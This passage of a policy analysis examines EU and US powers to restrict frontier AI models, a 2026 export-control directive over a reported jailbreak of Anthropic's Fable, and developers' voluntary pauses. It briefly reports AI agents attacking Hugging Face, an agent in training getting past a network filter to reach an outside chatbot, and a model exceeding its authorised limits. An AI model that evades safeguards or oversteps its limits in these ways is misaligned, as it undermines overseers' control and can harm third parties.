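| Ordered mitigation (EU, Article 93) | An evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk | Commission | EU Court of Justice |
| Restriction (FRONTIER Act) | An imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, at a hearing inside the department | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. |
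| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (EU, Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Commission | EU Court of Justice |

Governments do not always need more evidence to use a stronger power. On paper, the Commission needs a formal evaluation before it can order a safeguard, but not before it can order a recall.

### Fines for broken promises

To fine a company for breaking its own framework, California's attorney general has to prove only that a breach is more likely than not, the usual civil standard. If a framework promises two outside evaluations before each release and the company's contracts show only one, the case is nearly complete. The power is practical because the attorney general does not have to show that the model was dangerous, but the government still would not know what the missing evaluation would have found.

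The FRONTIER Act would raise the maximum penalty from California's $1 million per violation to $1 million per violation per day. It would also let a judge order a developer to comply. If the developer had promised not to release a model above a certain threshold, the judge could enforce that promise without deciding whether a catastrophe was likely.

State attorneys general could also bring these cases if they had opted in to receive reports. But under the US House bill, a state's case would stop while the US attorney general pursued the same violations, so a weak federal case could delay a stronger state case for years.

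The bill gives the government less power when a licensed verifier finds that a very large developer's safeguards are inadequate. The developer must describe how it will respond, and the government can fine it for failing to send that description or for lying in it. The bill sets no penalty for leaving the problem unfixed, although the Under Secretary of Commerce might be able to issue a regulation requiring a fix. Without such a regulation, the government's main remedy would be an emergency order, which it could use only if the danger were catastrophic.

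In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider for breaching the AI Act, failing to answer a request for information under Article 91, or supplying incorrect information. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* also lists fines for ignoring a measure ordered under Article 93 and for refusing access for an evaluation. These extra grounds can matter more than the original breach, because they let the Commission fine a company for refusing to cooperate.

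To fine a provider, the Commission has to show that it acted intentionally or negligently, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. When it sets the amount, it considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so its judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, not just check how the Commission reached it.

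### What the Commission can order

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Scientific Panel may start the EU's process by sending a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons, but the panel does not have to prove the danger.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three things the Commission may tell a provider to do. The Commission may require steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of model providers. It may require safeguards if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

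The Commission can use the safeguards clause only after a full evaluation, which makes the clause hard to use in an emergency. The recall clause has no such condition, so when the Commission needs to act quickly, it might find a recall easier to justify, even though a recall is harsher. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a company could ask why a narrower safeguard would not have been enough. The Act would work better in emergencies if it let the Commission order temporary safeguards during an evaluation.

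Providers have some protection. The AI Office may begin a structured dialogue before the Commission orders anything, and the Commission can make a provider's offer to reduce a risk legally binding. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* says providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. These rights normally include at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

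The Court of Justice can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*). A decision stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it. EU courts tend to give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, so a company that disagreed with the AI Office's reading of a biological weapons test would probably do better to challenge gaps in the evidence than to ask judges to reassess the science.

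### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could be total or limited to particular users, purposes or means of access. For example, the Secretary could stop a model from running unattended on the open internet while allowing its ordinary chat service to continue.

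The process has two stages, a provisional order and a final one, and runs as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a *provisional order* on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of that request and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
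3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is earlier.
4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a *final order* with a written finding. It lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding, with no limit on the number of renewals.

The Secretary bears the burden only at the hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting rules, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a much lower standard than "more likely than not".

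After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and in practice the developer has to show what the Secretary got wrong. The judge reviews whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and gave a sensible explanation, not whether the judge would have made the same decision.

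No court could review a provisional order before a final one, except on a constitutional claim. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no judge would consider whether the evidence had supported it. A company could lose its best model for 45 days on evidence that only the Commerce Department had weighed. Congress could avoid this by allowing a quick appeal after, for example, ten days, and keeping the order in force while the judge decided.

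The word "imminent" also limits the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Taken literally, these definitions cover a risk that exists today even if the harm might not occur for ten years. The sponsors presumably meant something more urgent, and they could make that clear by requiring a specified probability of harm within a specified number of months.

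Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for a single violation lasting all 45 days. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, section 8 would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would also bind the president. But officials could still use older laws with fewer safeguards if they claimed a smaller or different danger, which would give them a strange incentive to avoid alleging the gravest threat.

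### The directive of 12 June 2026

The government has already used an older law in this way. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

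The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security, a national security law site. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the department's action as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

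Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on two provisions. One is a rule against exports for military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other lets agencies place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models made possible.

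It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. A customer in Paris sends a question and receives an answer, but never receives the weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that foreign companies can extract the technology by training their own models on the answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument is unconvincing because the rules do not treat ordinary compiled software as a release of its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

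Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as information needed to build a cyberweapon, might be controlled technology. That would more easily justify controlling dangerous answers than banning all foreign use. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

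Whether or not the letter was legal, it was poorly suited to the danger. The government was worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards, but an American criminal could do that as easily as a foreign spy, and the letter did not apply to Americans. The letter also covered Mythos, although the reported weakness was in Fable's safeguards. Export law controls who receives a technology, but it gives officials no obvious way to order a company to fix a product for all its users.

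### The evidence made public

The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

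Anthropic gave a very different account on the day of the order. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). According to Anthropic, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

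By the end of June, Anthropic had published more detail. In one case, Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all eight could do it. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

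If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could check it fairly easily. The tests show that the report was weak evidence for taking Fable away from hundreds of millions of people, though they don't show that Fable was safe in general.

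The company's argument might not succeed under the FRONTIER Act. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with cyberweapons that is "not publicly available", which seems to exclude help that any public model can give. But the bill's separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model. The Secretary could argue from this exception that a model can pose a catastrophic risk even if other public models give the same help. Congress should decide which reading it wants, because the June dispute centred on the comparison with other models.

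### How the directive ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* cites a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models.

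Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter blocked harmless coding requests more often too. It is hard to tell whether the government improved safety or mainly obtained a promise of cooperation. Lutnick described the two weeks as work to "analyze and approve" Fable, although no statute required his approval (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*).

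No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to annul it, according to The Next Web (2026). The company dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Any challenger would have found a longer dispute difficult, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control statute from ordinary court review of agency action. Legion would probably have had to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

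In the same month, the White House took a milder but even less formal step, asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman said he did not mind extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers". The government can make such a request without publishing evidence, and a court has nothing to review. But a company may feel unable to refuse when it has just seen a competitor lose two models.

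### Could a judge trust the government's reasons?

Anthropic did win a court case over a separate measure. In February the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow unlimited use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She also found that the Pentagon had not given Anthropic proper notice or followed its own procedures, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

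Government lawyers had argued that the Pentagon cannot assess AI models as it would a piece of hardware because they are so "enormous and opaque." But every large model is opaque, so this could not explain why the Pentagon had singled out one company. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She also thought officials were inconsistent in discussing using Mythos for sensitive work while calling its maker a threat.

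The ruling does not decide whether the June directive was lawful. The government was expected to contest the ruling, and a related case is pending in the appeals court in Washington. The ruling shows why written reasons matter, because the judge could compare what officials said about the danger with their emails and later conduct. If the Commerce Department had been required to publish a technical finding in June, outsiders could have checked that finding against the jailbreak.

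Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It has begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it.

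Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published relevant methods. The Secretary could therefore avoid the requirement by never publishing any. A better bill would set a deadline for publishing methods, and the companies' scale would be a reasonable starting point. But companies should not have the final say over a scale that the government would use to decide when their own products are too dangerous to sell.

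### The argument over evidence

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI. Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should both draw on evidence and produce more of it. They recommended encouraging tests before release, making large companies disclose more about safety, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers.

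Bommasani and others had earlier argued for judging a model by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Anthropic defended Fable on essentially these grounds. This is a sensible way to decide whether to withdraw one model, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk across many models. If each new model adds 5 percent to an attacker's abilities, no single release looks serious, but after 15 releases those abilities have roughly doubled.

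Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. They also noted that tobacco and oil companies had called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They listed 15 goals for laws that would help officials find and study AI risks.

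The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was disputing evidence that already existed. For many possible AI catastrophes, there may be little evidence for companies to hide. The history of tobacco therefore supports compulsory disclosure more than it supports banning a model because of a theoretical risk.

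The two papers agree on much of what governments should do first. Both recommend laws that produce information, and the framework, audit and incident-reporting duties described earlier are laws of this kind. The papers differ mainly in emphasis. Bommasani and his co-authors worry more about policies based on hype, while Casper and his co-authors worry more about officials who wait too long.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, says governments face an *evidence dilemma*. Measures adopted early may prove unnecessary or useless, but if governments wait for conclusive evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The report describes two partial solutions. Governments and companies can agree in advance on what evidence will trigger particular safeguards, or developers can be required to provide evidence of safety before release.

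Requiring evidence of safety shifts the burden of proof to the developer. This matters most when evidence is scarce, because whoever bears the burden then loses. If no good test exists for whether a new model can help make a pathogen, the company may release the model if officials must prove that it can, but not if the company must prove that it can't. None of the American frontier laws places that burden on the developer, and doing so for every model could block many harmless ones. The requirement would be easier to defend for a model that had already crossed a danger threshold in the company's own tests.

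### A simple decision rule

One way to think about how much evidence is enough is to compare what an intervention prevents with what it costs. A government should act when:

probability × effectiveness × harm > cost

Here *probability* is the chance that the harm occurs if the government does nothing, and *effectiveness* is the share of that chance that the intervention removes. Suppose a pause would cost $700 million and halve the chance of harm. The lowest probability at which the pause is worthwhile is its cost divided by the product of effectiveness and harm.

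| Harm if the catastrophe happens | Lowest probability that justifies the pause |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | None, since even certain harm would not be enough |
| $1.4 billion | 100% |
| $7 billion | 20% |
| $20 billion | 7% |
| $200 billion | 0.7% |

The government should act to prevent a $20 billion harm even if the chance of it happening is only 7 percent. A law that required officials to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not would therefore stop them from acting in many cases where they should. A court could still require good evidence that the risk was at least 7 percent.

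The $1 billion row shows a problem with the FRONTIER Act, which counts a risk of damage just above that amount as catastrophic. The Secretary could then legally impose a pause that cost more than it could possibly save. The bill requires the Secretary to find a danger, but not to compare it with the cost of the order or assess whether the order would work.

The June directive's main weakness was its limited effectiveness. If attackers can get the same help from eight other models, switching off Fable prevents very little. If the pause were 5 percent effective instead of 50, a $20 billion harm would have to be 70 percent likely to justify the $700 million cost. Officials who want to restrict a single model should have to explain what would stop people from switching to another.

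The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- *Learning.* A short pause may be worthwhile because it gives testers time to find out whether the danger is real. Waiting can also produce information, if the harm would develop slowly enough to notice.
- *Who pays.* The company and its users bear most of the cost of a pause, while strangers may bear the harm. A company that makes the calculation for itself will count the first more carefully than the second.
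- *Lives.* The rule needs deaths in dollars. American agencies commonly use about $13 million per life, which puts 51 deaths at some $660 million, less than the cost of this pause. Many people would reject that conclusion, and the formula cannot tell them they are wrong.
- *Permanence.* A society can recover from a loss of $20 billion but not from every catastrophe, and multiplying by a larger number may not capture the difference.
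- *Behaviour.* If one report can close a company's best product, its staff may write fewer reports. Amazon might also hesitate before it tells officials about another jailbreak.

The probability is as hard to measure here as in the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments, so an official who disliked the company could pick a high figure. The rule is still useful because it makes people state their assumptions, and a judge or a rival expert can challenge the most important one.

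It also favours narrow and reversible measures. If restricting only the model's dangerous use cost $70 million and worked as well as the full pause, a probability of 0.7 percent would be enough to justify it. So it makes sense to let officials impose a short, limited restriction based on early evidence, and to require more evidence before they extend it. The FRONTIER Act's two stages broadly follow this idea, but the Secretary could use the first stage to halt a model completely.

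### The companies' own pauses

Companies can pause work on much weaker evidence than any government can, because they do not have to prove anything to anyone. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

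OpenAI paused again in September, saying it would stop other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India, citing the company's report, attributes the pause to an agent in training that got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead links it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

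A question to a chatbot would fall far short of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commission might not have been able to act either, because the model was still in training. OpenAI could act because it had the logs, understood what the agent had done, and could stop a training run without a hearing.

The same freedom makes these pauses unreliable, because the company decides when a pause starts, how much it covers and when the new safeguards are good enough. Competition can also lead a company to abandon a commitment before it ever has to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A legislature could make voluntary pauses more useful by requiring a large developer to tell its supervisor, in confidence, why it paused and what evidence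 it relied on when it resumed. This would add little burden, though Congress should make sure that a company that paused early was not worse off than one that kept going.

### Investigations under older laws

Investigators can also act without a frontier AI law. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have been the original reason. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. Congress can demand documents and testimony but cannot fine a company.

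The FTC can demand records before it has proof of a violation, but if the company refuses, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the demand. To bring a case, the agency must have reason to believe that the company broke the law. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if the practice's benefits do not outweigh that injury. This test is close to the decision rule above, and it already applies to every AI company in the country.

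A published safety framework could also become evidence of deception. If a company advertised that it tested every model for cyberattack capabilities but did not, the FTC could argue that the company had misled its customers. This would be similar to California's penalty for breaking a framework, but it would apply nationwide and be weaker, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates that order.

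State attorneys general can enforce similar consumer laws, and penalties under some of them can add up quickly. California's allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts may count each misled customer as a separate violation. At 401 violations, the maximum exceeds SB 53's $1 million limit for a single violation. A judge can impose much less, but a company that made a false safety claim to millions of users could still face a larger penalty under the consumer law than under SB 53.

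Governments can act fastest under these laws when the harm is visible. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI in January 2026 over sexual images people were making with Grok, and two days later he ordered the company to stop. Anyone could see the images, so he did not need a test report or a whistleblower. If a company's model had helped a user work on a pathogen, or a spy had copied its weights, he would first have needed somebody inside the company to notice and tell him.
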